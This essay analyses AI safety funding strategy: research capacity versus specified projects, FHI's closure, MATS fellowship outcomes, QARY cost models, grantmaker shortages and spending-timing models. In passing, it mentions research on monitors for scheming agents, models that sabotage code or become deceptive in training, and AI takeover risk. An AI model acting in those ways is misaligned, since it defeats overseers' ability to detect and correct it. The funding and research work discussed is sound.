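The organization that receives the money, rather than the donor, may be the one that gets to use the option. Thanks to major support in 2020 and 2021, MIRI didn't need another fundraiser until late 2025, so it could change direction without first persuading its donors. Someone who had given money for mathematics might have found that she was now helping to fund a campaign to halt frontier AI research. Her gift would have become more valuable if she agreed with the campaign, but if she feared that a halt would concentrate power, her money would have been supporting something she opposed.

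### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, had less trouble changing subjects. One of its main early topics was the ethics of human enhancement. By about 2010 its researchers had decided that this was likely to matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk at the time, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Dafoe joined to set up a governance programme, which became FHI's largest team.

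In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) attributes some of this flexibility to how FHI employed people. It offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual candidates, and extended perhaps 30% of them. FHI therefore changed partly by changing its staff. This is a good way to keep an institution flexible, but most of the staff have to find another job when their contracts end.

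Unconditional funding also helped. In its early years FHI depended on academic grants, including one from an EU project on enhancement, and did some less relevant research to cover its costs. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

A large part of that grant remained unspent. FHI belonged to the Faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring, and senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to make one small grant usable after the funder and the university had both approved it. The Faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the governance team left the university in 2021 to become an independent organization. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April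 2024.

Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his account is biased. The Faculty might describe the same events quite differently. He accepts some of the blame, since he thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

FHI had interdisciplinary researchers and millions of pounds, and had already changed its subject at least once, so a funder in 2018 could reasonably have rated its convertibility as high. She might have missed that a third party could stop it from hiring. Before making a grant like this, she could ask who has to approve a new post and whether the team could keep its money if it left its host institution.

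Some of what the grants had paid for survived the closure. The governance team did well on its own, and many of the junior researchers went on to other work in the area. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits FHI with seeding entire fields. Once an institution closes, though, its people and ideas can no longer be redirected together.

### Researchers who change subject

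The funder can't estimate *r* from two well-known organizations, particularly as groups that fail to adapt seldom publish long accounts of it. The data on individual scientists are much better. Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia, and measured how far each author had moved from earlier work. They found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had and the harder it was to publish. The penalty also appeared when an unexpected event had pushed researchers into a new area, which is roughly what would happen if new evidence about AI risk led the funder to redirect her grantees.

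The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the study's data and broad applicability but questions its interpretation. The reviewer thought the benefits of changing subject needed more attention, and that shifts in journal preferences or the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

Even if the penalty is entirely real, a funder shouldn't take *r* directly from it. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and a little-cited study of an urgent question may do more to prevent a catastrophe than a famous one on the old subject. The value of a move also depends on who else would do the work. A newcomer to an established field competes with specialists, but gradual disempowerment has hardly any, so a computer scientist who switches to it may be doing work that nobody else would do. The data are therefore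 a good reason to doubt that convertibility is near 1 for a long move, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is 0.8 or 0.4.

### Holding money instead

A dollar set aside for narrow work can buy broad work just as well, so *r* is 1 for money. If *q* is 0.5, saving is worth 8 and capacity is worth 6.4.

But saved money funds no training or research, so the funder is less likely to learn anything while she waits. Suppose she has only a 20% chance of learning from other people's work which model is right. Saving is then worth 6.8. Now suppose she can raise the chance to 50% by spending a tenth of her budget on research. Saving the whole budget would be worth 8 at those odds, so saving the remaining 90% is worth 7.2. With these numbers, she should be willing to spend up to 15% of the budget on such research. Greaves and MacAskill present research and saving as complementary, and in this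 example combining them does better than saving alone.

All this assumes that money buys as much later as it does now. If later money buys less than about 83% as much, the combination is worth less than 6, and she should have funded the narrow project at the start. A shortage of trained people would reduce what later money buys, as would a catastrophe before she has spent it. FHI's experience shows that an organization can have money and still be unable to hire.

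Investment returns are a reason to wait. MIRI kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, and after a year of rebuilding it still had enough to cover about two years' expenses, partly because the market did well in 2024. Greaves and MacAskill expect compound returns to make up for the risk that a future government would misuse a long-term fund. A private funder runs a similar risk if she leaves the decision to trustees who may not share her view of AI. But returns over a few years are small. At 5% a year, money saved for three years grows by about 16%, which wouldn't make up for a fall of a third in what it can buy.

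Saving also works much better for one funder than for all of them. If everyone waits for someone else to find out which risk model is right, nobody pays for the research. When they do decide to spend, they will all try to hire the same few people.

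## What capacity funding buys

The hiring pool is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025: 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100, so the technical workforce grew by about 26% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 71%. The technical and non-technical categories don't match the two kinds of risk model, since someone drafting rules about deceptive models does non-technical work on a narrow problem.

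Some of the field's people work at AI companies, but outsiders can only estimate how many. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* commissioned an estimate from the data firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. The firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but declined to supply a better one.

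Funding has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If the field has kept growing at about 40% a year, it now has around 1,500 people, and this one funder's expected 2026 commitments come to about $650,000 per person. That overstates what each person has to spend, because some grants last several years and pay for computing as well as salaries. But it suggests that a shortage of people to fund is now holding up many grants.

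### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the foundation's work into three categories. "Visibility" means helping society see what AI can do, for example by testing its hacking ability. "Safeguards" are technical and policy measures against AI risks. "Capacity" covers scholarships, training programmes and introductory courses.

That last heading is narrower than research capacity, because a standing team that tracks AI progress is listed under "visibility". The foundation didn't divide its billion dollars between general capacity and specified research in its announcement, so the last column below is a judgement based on what each grant pays for.

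| Source of money | Amount | Purpose | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Resolution, a new organization for alignment research | Capacity in one research area |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million for two years | Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models | Capacity in one research area |
| Coefficient Giving | $68 million for three years | Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress | General capacity |
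| Coefficient Giving | $10 million | An institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety | Capacity in one research area |
| Several funders | Over $30 million | FAR.AI's research, governance team, fellowships and events | A mixture |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Some 60 alignment projects | Specified research |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | 11 projects | Specified research |

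The first four grants add up to about $308 million, and nearly four-fifths of that goes to organizations or people expected to work on technical safety. They can change projects easily, but moving to a broad risk model would be a much bigger change. Coefficient Giving chose these grants as examples, so the proportion may differ across its whole portfolio.

The two funds at the bottom of the table are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names projects such as a monitor for scheming AI agents and a detector for disguised biological threats. The forum, an industry body, plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly scoped research into urgent bottlenecks, an approach close to Dafoe's product model.

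### Training fellowships

MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is the best-documented of the training programmes. A donor's money first pays for a place. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks, and about three-quarters continue for another 6 to 12 months. Some publish a paper, and many then look for a job in the field.

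Far more people apply for these places than get them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, when there were about 120 offers. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes similar demand for a policy fellowship. But donors can't judge how good the resulting research will be from these numbers. An internal analysis by MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, while the number of applications varied between 878 and 1,454. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* also reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so adding up applications across cohorts counts some people more than once.

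Mentoring is probably the main constraint. MATS places its 120 or so fellows with about 100 mentors. If supervising a fellow takes a tenth of a mentor's time for 12 weeks, each cohort requires nearly three person-years of experienced researchers' work. The field can supply that, but it has to come from people whom other organizations also want to hire, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year.

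Mentors also decide much of what the fellows learn. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four programmes and describes each project as a bet on a line of research. A donor who means to fund general capacity is therefore also backing the mentors' current interests.

The newest detailed results for MATS come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 of them by cohort. Among those 106, about 64% had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. The figures are lower for the most recent cohorts, which had less time to publish. Participation was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

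The employment figures are harder to use. The table implies that about 95% of these respondents were at an AI safety organization, while the accompanying text gives a range of roughly 50% to 80% or more. The table also puts about 81% at a frontier AI company, so either the two categories overlap heavily or the figures contain mistakes. MATS states in its call for applicants that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

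Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill improves a person's research, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job that someone equally good would otherwise have had.

### Who would have entered anyway

Programmes like MATS choose people who are already capable and keen to work on AI safety, so many of them would have entered the field without help. Counting all the alumni who work in the field credits the programme with ability and motivation they already had.

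Suppose a programme spends $50,000 on each of 120 fellows, or $6 million in total (these numbers are invented). If 80% of the fellows go on to work in the field, that is 96 people at $62,500 each. But if 60% of the fellows would have done so anyway, the programme has added only 24 people, at $250,000 each. If 75% would have done so anyway, it has added only six, at $1 million each, even though the employment rate is still 80%.

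In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of fellows said they might have spent the winter on independent alignment research without a mentor if they hadn't joined the program, 13% said they might have done such research with a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could give more than one answer, and the question covered only that winter, so the answers don't show how many would eventually have joined the field.

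A programme can still do good by getting someone started sooner. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni, or 46% of those from the first four programmes, answered a survey for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Ten percent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. A count of who has a job several years later does not show this kind of effect.

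Economists have faced the same problem with elite colleges, whose graduates tend to do well partly because the colleges admit promising students. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) uses a variant of a method that compares people with similar applications and admissions who went to different colleges. For men, the apparent benefit of a more selective college disappeared. The result shows how misleading a simple comparison can be, though fellowships may be more useful than selective colleges because they teach a specific kind of work.

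A fellowship could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Better still, it could draw lots among applicants who all seem good enough. It would then follow both groups for several years and have reviewers judge their research without knowing who attended. Selection is uncertain enough to make a lottery reasonable. MATS found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

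With 60 people in each group, a difference between 80% and 60% working in the field would be about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly convincing. Detecting smaller effects would require several cohorts. Some people who lost the draw would apply again and get in, so the evaluators would have to count everyone in the group the first draw assigned them to. Others would join a different fellowship, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option, which is what a donor paying for one more place at MATS needs to know.

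### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used a model to estimate how much extra research various programmes would produce. It measured the result in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The definition assumes that the work happens now and that its subject is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (AI systems' resistance to inputs designed to fool them).

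Other work counts for more or less than this. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a professor a weight of 10, and a PhD student or engineer a weight of 0.1. The QARYs from one participant are

*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) *dt*,

with the integral running from now to 60 years from now. Here *s* is the weight for the person's role and *a* is ability. The functions inside the integral are hours worked, relevance of the subject, productivity, a discount for later work, and the probability of still being in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

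The simplest case in the post is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start work in two years and spend 58 years on adversarial robustness. Without the programme, the students would have chosen subjects irrelevant to safety. The expected contribution per student is therefore 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

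This simple case doesn't discount later work. In the main models, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. Applying that discount reduces the 58 years to the equivalent of 2.9, so the programme produces about 3 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58, a 95% reduction.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
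| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Directly funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Directly funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The stipends look twice as good as paying an experienced scientist, and the Atlas Fellowship looks far worse, mainly because each place cost so much. But these results rest on guesses, most of them made second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They assume that the scientist and the PhD student are both ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher. If the scientist were only average, they would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the student group would look about eight times as good as the scientist.

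The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The paper also treats a 30% discount as plausible, and a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years might use a higher one. In its results, the student group ranks first at very high discounts and joint last at very low ones, partly because it includes PhD students, who start producing research soon.

The method is still useful because it shows that even an apparently neutral measure of research capacity depends on beliefs about how the catastrophe would happen. The function *r* represents how relevant a subject is, and the 2023 models valued only technical safety research, so they would have counted a graduate who moved to studying labour's share of income as a loss. A funder who gives the broad model serious weight would have to choose different values of *r*, which could change the ranking of the programmes.

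### Academic research

Academic grants often go to people who already know how to do research. The donor pays a university, which gives a researcher time to write papers or hires a student to do so. An established economist or cryptographer can start sooner than a new PhD student, who may need five years to finish the degree.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing resources and expert guidance. The subjects include game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity.

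OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, gave a reason that resembles the argument for a robust option. It wanted to support research that would still matter if current methods stopped scaling, because progress in AI might come from breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. This is an argument for robustness to different technical futures within the narrow model. It leaves largely open whether the research would help if people gradually lost influence to systems that worked as intended.

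The case for capacity funding is weakest on what happens after the grant ends. A computer scientist may return to the work her department rewards, leaving the donor with a paper and perhaps a student who wants to continue. In the 2023 models, the benefits of directly funding a scientist or PhD student stop when the money does. That assumption may be too pessimistic, and a donor could check it by asking what earlier grantees are working on two years after their grants ended.

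### New organizations

A donor who wants to start an organization has to find a founder first. The Coefficient Giving post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. This work includes policy advice in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. Coefficient Giving now tries to recruit founders itself, partly from the staff of AI companies.

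Training programmes can help create new organizations. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research and says it would almost certainly not exist without MATS. He said this in an advertisement for the programme, but he is unusually well placed to judge. If one alumnus starts an organization that employs dozens of people, an average of alumni outcomes may miss much of what a fellowship achieved.

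Once an organization exists, it has to hire experienced people. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview.

Other organizations are trying to grow at the same time. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If one of them hires a researcher from another, the field gains only the difference in value between her work in the two jobs. A grant adds more if it brings in someone from a job outside AI safety, even if she is somewhat less experienced.

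### Compute and access to models

Computing time is one of the easier things for a donor to buy, and it is now a large part of what a researcher costs. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $8,000 a month for computing and a stipend of $5,000. Anthropic's fellows in the United States get about $15,000 a month for computing, a little less than they earn, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public technical work.

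Money doesn't buy access to models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces. OpenAI's programme gives fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

Public access is enough for many experiments, such as testing whether a monitor notices when a model sabotages code. It is much less useful for learning how a company's newest model came to behave deceptively during training. Research on broad models has a similar problem, because companies hold the best data on how people use AI. In both cases the main obstacle is getting a company's permission, which a donor may be able to influence only by helping to fund outside evaluators or advocates of laws requiring access.

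### The people who give out the money

The May 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. If the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

If a grantmaker gives out $30 million a year that would otherwise go out a year later, the gain is the value of spending it a year sooner, not the full $30 million. With the 20% discount from the 2023 models, that gain is about $6 million, many times what a grantmaker is likely to cost. It would be larger if the backlog kept growing, or if a good grantmaker found projects that nobody else would have.

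A commenter asked why funding had to be delayed at all. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, brings in temporary recommenders who investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

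The reply was that these organizations might want other donors, might have received a grant recently, or might be waiting for a review. Their extra spending might also do some good but fall below the foundation's standard. And many of the new staff would look for gaps and recruit founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. Quick grants could therefore be worth making and still do less good per dollar than slower ones. But the reply included a concession that part of the shortage comes from the foundation's choice of standard and method, and a funder who disagreed with those choices could spend money faster.

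The limit has changed over time. In 2021, thezvi, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, struggled to find worthy applications (*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, 2025). By 2024 there were plenty, but not enough time to investigate all the promising ones seriously.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the grant to the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Faster decisions probably help at the moment, but they make estimates less reliable, which worsens the optimizer's curse.

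### Recruiting donors

Donors can also build capacity by paying for work that raises more money. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety and said it could typically offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next grants from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Coefficient Giving wants more donors and published no calculation for this estimate, but the reasons for it are plausible. Good Ventures doesn't fund some kinds of groups, such as certain conservative organizations, and a European policy group may have more influence if its money comes from Europe.

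A new donor can also allow an existing one to give more. Suppose an organization won't let one foundation provide more than a share *m* of its budget. Each dollar from someone else then allows the foundation to give as much as *m*/(1 − *m*) dollars more, which is one dollar if the limit is half the budget and 50 cents if it is a third.

Without the match, the released dollar would have been used elsewhere. If it would have done 1 unit of good there and does 2 units at this organization, the match adds 1 unit. The new donor's own dollar adds 2, for a total of 3. Counting the full value of both dollars would give 4, which overstates the effect of the match.

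Advisers can make the same mistake as training programmes if they count all the money they direct as money they raised. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will move about $350 million in 2026 with 13 staff, up from $60 million in 2025. If a fifth of the $350 million would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, Longview will have raised $70 million, or more than $5 million per employee. That would still be an excellent return, and Longview might also add a lot of value by improving how the other $280 million is spent.

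Raising money helps most when someone is ready to spend it well. When grantmakers or mentors are in short supply, another donor's gift may only lengthen the wait for their time, unless the donor brings her own staff or supports projects that the large funders can't.

### New wealth from AI companies

The bulletin's figures, many of which are guesses, imply that the main funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and will give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some double-counting. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for an estimated $250 million of the 2026 total and had two staff working on that funding.

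Much more funding may be coming. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described a further $40 billion a year that depended on two stock market listings. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had listed its shares by late November. The listing may make it easier for the company's employees and early investors to turn their holdings into donations.

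If all $40 billion arrived and went to AI safety, funding would be 22 times the present $1.8 billion. On Karnofsky's assumption that ten times the money does twice the good, it would achieve only about two and a half times as much. The main effect would be to make money less scarce relative to founders, experienced researchers, mentors and grantmakers. That strengthens the case for funding those people now, and Coefficient Giving gives this as one of its reasons for growing quickly. It thinks resources that organizations receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan.

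Much of the new money will also depend on the value of a few companies. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. He suspects that existing donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, seemed to have modest direct exposure in late 2025. They had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit vehicle, and Forbes India's *Change agents* valued it at about $500 million, compared with some $21 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation. Their other investments could also fall in an AI crash.

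Another of Chen's contacts suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding may be worth less if AI progress stalls. That is partly right, since work on a sudden takeover would become less urgent. But organizations that had doubled in size would have to lay off people they had just trained, and the field might need them again if progress resumed. Commitments for two or three years, like those to Redwood and Epoch, give some protection if the funder has already set the money aside.

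## Whether capacity arrives in time

A training grant helps only once someone has finished training, found a job and produced a result that others can use. Suppose a programme takes three months to choose its fellows, three months to teach them and nine months to support those who stay on, who then need three months to find work. The delay is then 1.5 years. This is a moderate assumption, since some fellows publish before they finish and doctoral students take much longer.

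The funder needs to know how much time is left before the critical decisions. Under the narrow model, these might be a company's decisions about whether to train and deploy a system it can't control. Under the broad model there may be no single moment, so she could use the last point at which people can still change course. If the deadline is 2, 5 or 10 years away, each person she trains can work for 0.5, 3.5 or 8.5 years before it.

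The cost of each of those years includes the graduates' pay as well as a share of the training cost. The table is based on assumed costs of $100,000 per person for training and then $200,000 a year for salary and computing.

| Time until the decisive decisions | Years of work per person | Cost per year of work, training only | Cost per year of work, salary included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
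| 5 years | 3.5 | $29,000 | $229,000 |
| 10 years | 8.5 | $12,000 | $212,000 |

If the funder leaves out salaries, training looks 17 times as expensive with a two-year wait as with a ten-year wait. With salaries included, it is less than twice as expensive. The salaries count even if another donor pays them, unless that donor's money would not otherwise have gone to reducing AI risk.

Suppose she could instead hire an experienced researcher from outside the field today for $300,000 a year. Assuming the trainee and the experienced researcher would do equally good work, training is a better buy than hiring if the decisions are five or ten years away, but a worse one if they are two years away.

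The two-year case is probably worse than the table suggests. If a result takes six months to reach the people who could use it, a graduate who starts work six months before the decision contributes nothing to it. Mentors also lose research time. If a mentor gives a fellow a tenth of her time for 15 months, and her work is worth four times as much as the fellow's, the research she gives up is worth as much as the fellow's six months of work.

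### Uncertain dates and a growing field

If the funder gives each of these dates a one-third chance, she can expect about 4.2 years of work per trainee, but two-thirds of that comes from the ten-year case, in which many other people will have had time to work on the problem.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model around this point. Writing at the Future of Humanity Institute, he compared a little extra work on the safety of AI that arrives "soon", meaning within 20 years, with the same work on AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done before the deadline. An extra unit of work then matters in inverse proportion to that total. The value of work on the soon problem, divided by the value of work on the later one,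 is

(*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ).

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is all the work it will eventually receive. Researchers at the institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. They thought AI was over four times as likely to come later, but multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. This was mainly because today's researchers were nearly the only people who could ever work on the soon problem.

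That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows exponentially and making it 1% bigger now keeps it 1% bigger permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

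This growth model is about as favourable to capacity as a model could be, and Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that work on later AI is useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people doing it should aim for that. For early AI, he leaned towards direct work on the problem. He also warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the result. In the direct-work model, multiplying the estimates gives anything from 0.12, using the lowest, to 153, using the highest.

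The probabilities are the most dated part. He defined "soon" as before 2035. If someone now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before then as after, and the other medians are unchanged, the two ratios become 15 and 3, so even the growth model favours early AI.

The same reasoning changes the choice between training and hiring. Suppose the field has 1,500 people and grows by 40% a year. It will do about 3,600 person-years of work in the next two years, 16,400 in the next five and 105,000 in the next ten. If returns are logarithmic in the work done from now on, an extra person-year is worth 4.6 times as much if the decisions come after two years as after five, and 29 times as much as after ten.

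At the prices above, $1 million spent on training buys 2.5, 4.4 or 4.7 years of work, depending on the date, while $1 million spent on hiring experienced people buys 3.3 years whatever the date. If the three dates are equally likely, training buys more years on average. But when each year is weighted by what it achieves, hiring is about 15% ahead, because it buys more years at the two-year date, when work matters most. If the funder divides the remaining probability equally between the other two dates, training is better only when she gives the two-year date less than about a 14% chance. That threshold depends on the invented prices. Even if the field stopped growing, hiring would still be slightly ahead with all three dates equally likely.

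### How fast to spend

Delay also affects how quickly funders should give money away. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model of this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale, published the model.

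In the model, one funder controls all of the roughly $4 billion that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year she spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling spending makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast and the stock of influence only 1.15 times as fast. Influence also loses half its value in under three years. As research and influence accumulate, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder wants the spending schedule that makes success most likely, given her beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

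Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with one that spends 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year. The table shows how much better the best schedule did.

| Median date for AGI | Gain if the problem is easy | Gain if it is of medium difficulty | Gain if it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

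These are relative gains, so 37.6% would mean raising a 40% chance of success to about 55%. The best spending rate in the model is highest, at about 35% of capital a year, when the problem is hard and the median date is 2030. The gain there is only 12.3%, because money can't do much about a hard problem in a few years. With a hard problem and a 2050 median, the best rate is much closer to 4%, so changing the schedule achieves little. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% a year, should probably spend at least 5%.

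They acknowledged several limits. The user has to supply around 40 inputs, and Cook had thought about each of his own for "at least five minutes" and, for some inputs, no longer than that. The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which they expected to be its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and its method for solving the equations doesn't always find the best schedule.

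For a funder of capacity, a more important omission is training time. In the model, a dollar spent on research immediately adds to a single stock that combines trained researchers with technical knowledge. Cook and Corlouer noted that grantmakers can seed projects that make later money go further, but the model keeps returns constant over time, so it leaves out one of the main things capacity is supposed to do. The model supports spending sooner instead of saving, but a funder can't use it to choose between people and projects.

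Its dates and sums are also from 2022. The estimate was based on donors' fortunes totaling $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month.

### Which activities suit which date

Both models suggest concentrating on early dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, challenges this conclusion. It compares how much good someone could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

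An early date means fewer people working on the problem and a higher risk that AI takes over, so there is more risk to remove. A later date gives the field time to grow and to understand what it is doing. The authors add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. In 2027, a very fast transition might leave a handful of people in control. By 2045, China is more likely to be ahead, which they think would make extreme concentration of power more likely. In their two sets of estimates, a future without takeover is worth 29% and 54% more for 2035 than for 2027. On those figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

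Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet that condition, while funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It therefore suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, it favours focusing on dates ten or more years away. Much of that work belongs to the broad risk model, so a funder who gives that model more weight has more reason to pay for training that takes a long time.

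Some activities depend heavily on the date:

- Outreach to school and university students, support for candidates for junior political office, and an AI safety field in China all take years to pay off, so they lose most of their value if the date is 2027.
- Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if the date is early, as are investments in today's leading AI companies.

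Direct work aimed at an early date can also be useful later, because it leaves behind a group of researchers who can take on other problems. But a school programme whose students graduate in 2031 can't supply researchers before then.

These estimates are fragile. The authors admit that on another day they might have ranked the 2027 future highest. The estimates also leave out how likely each future is, so a funder who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should still favour 2027 if she could cut the risk by the same amount in either case.

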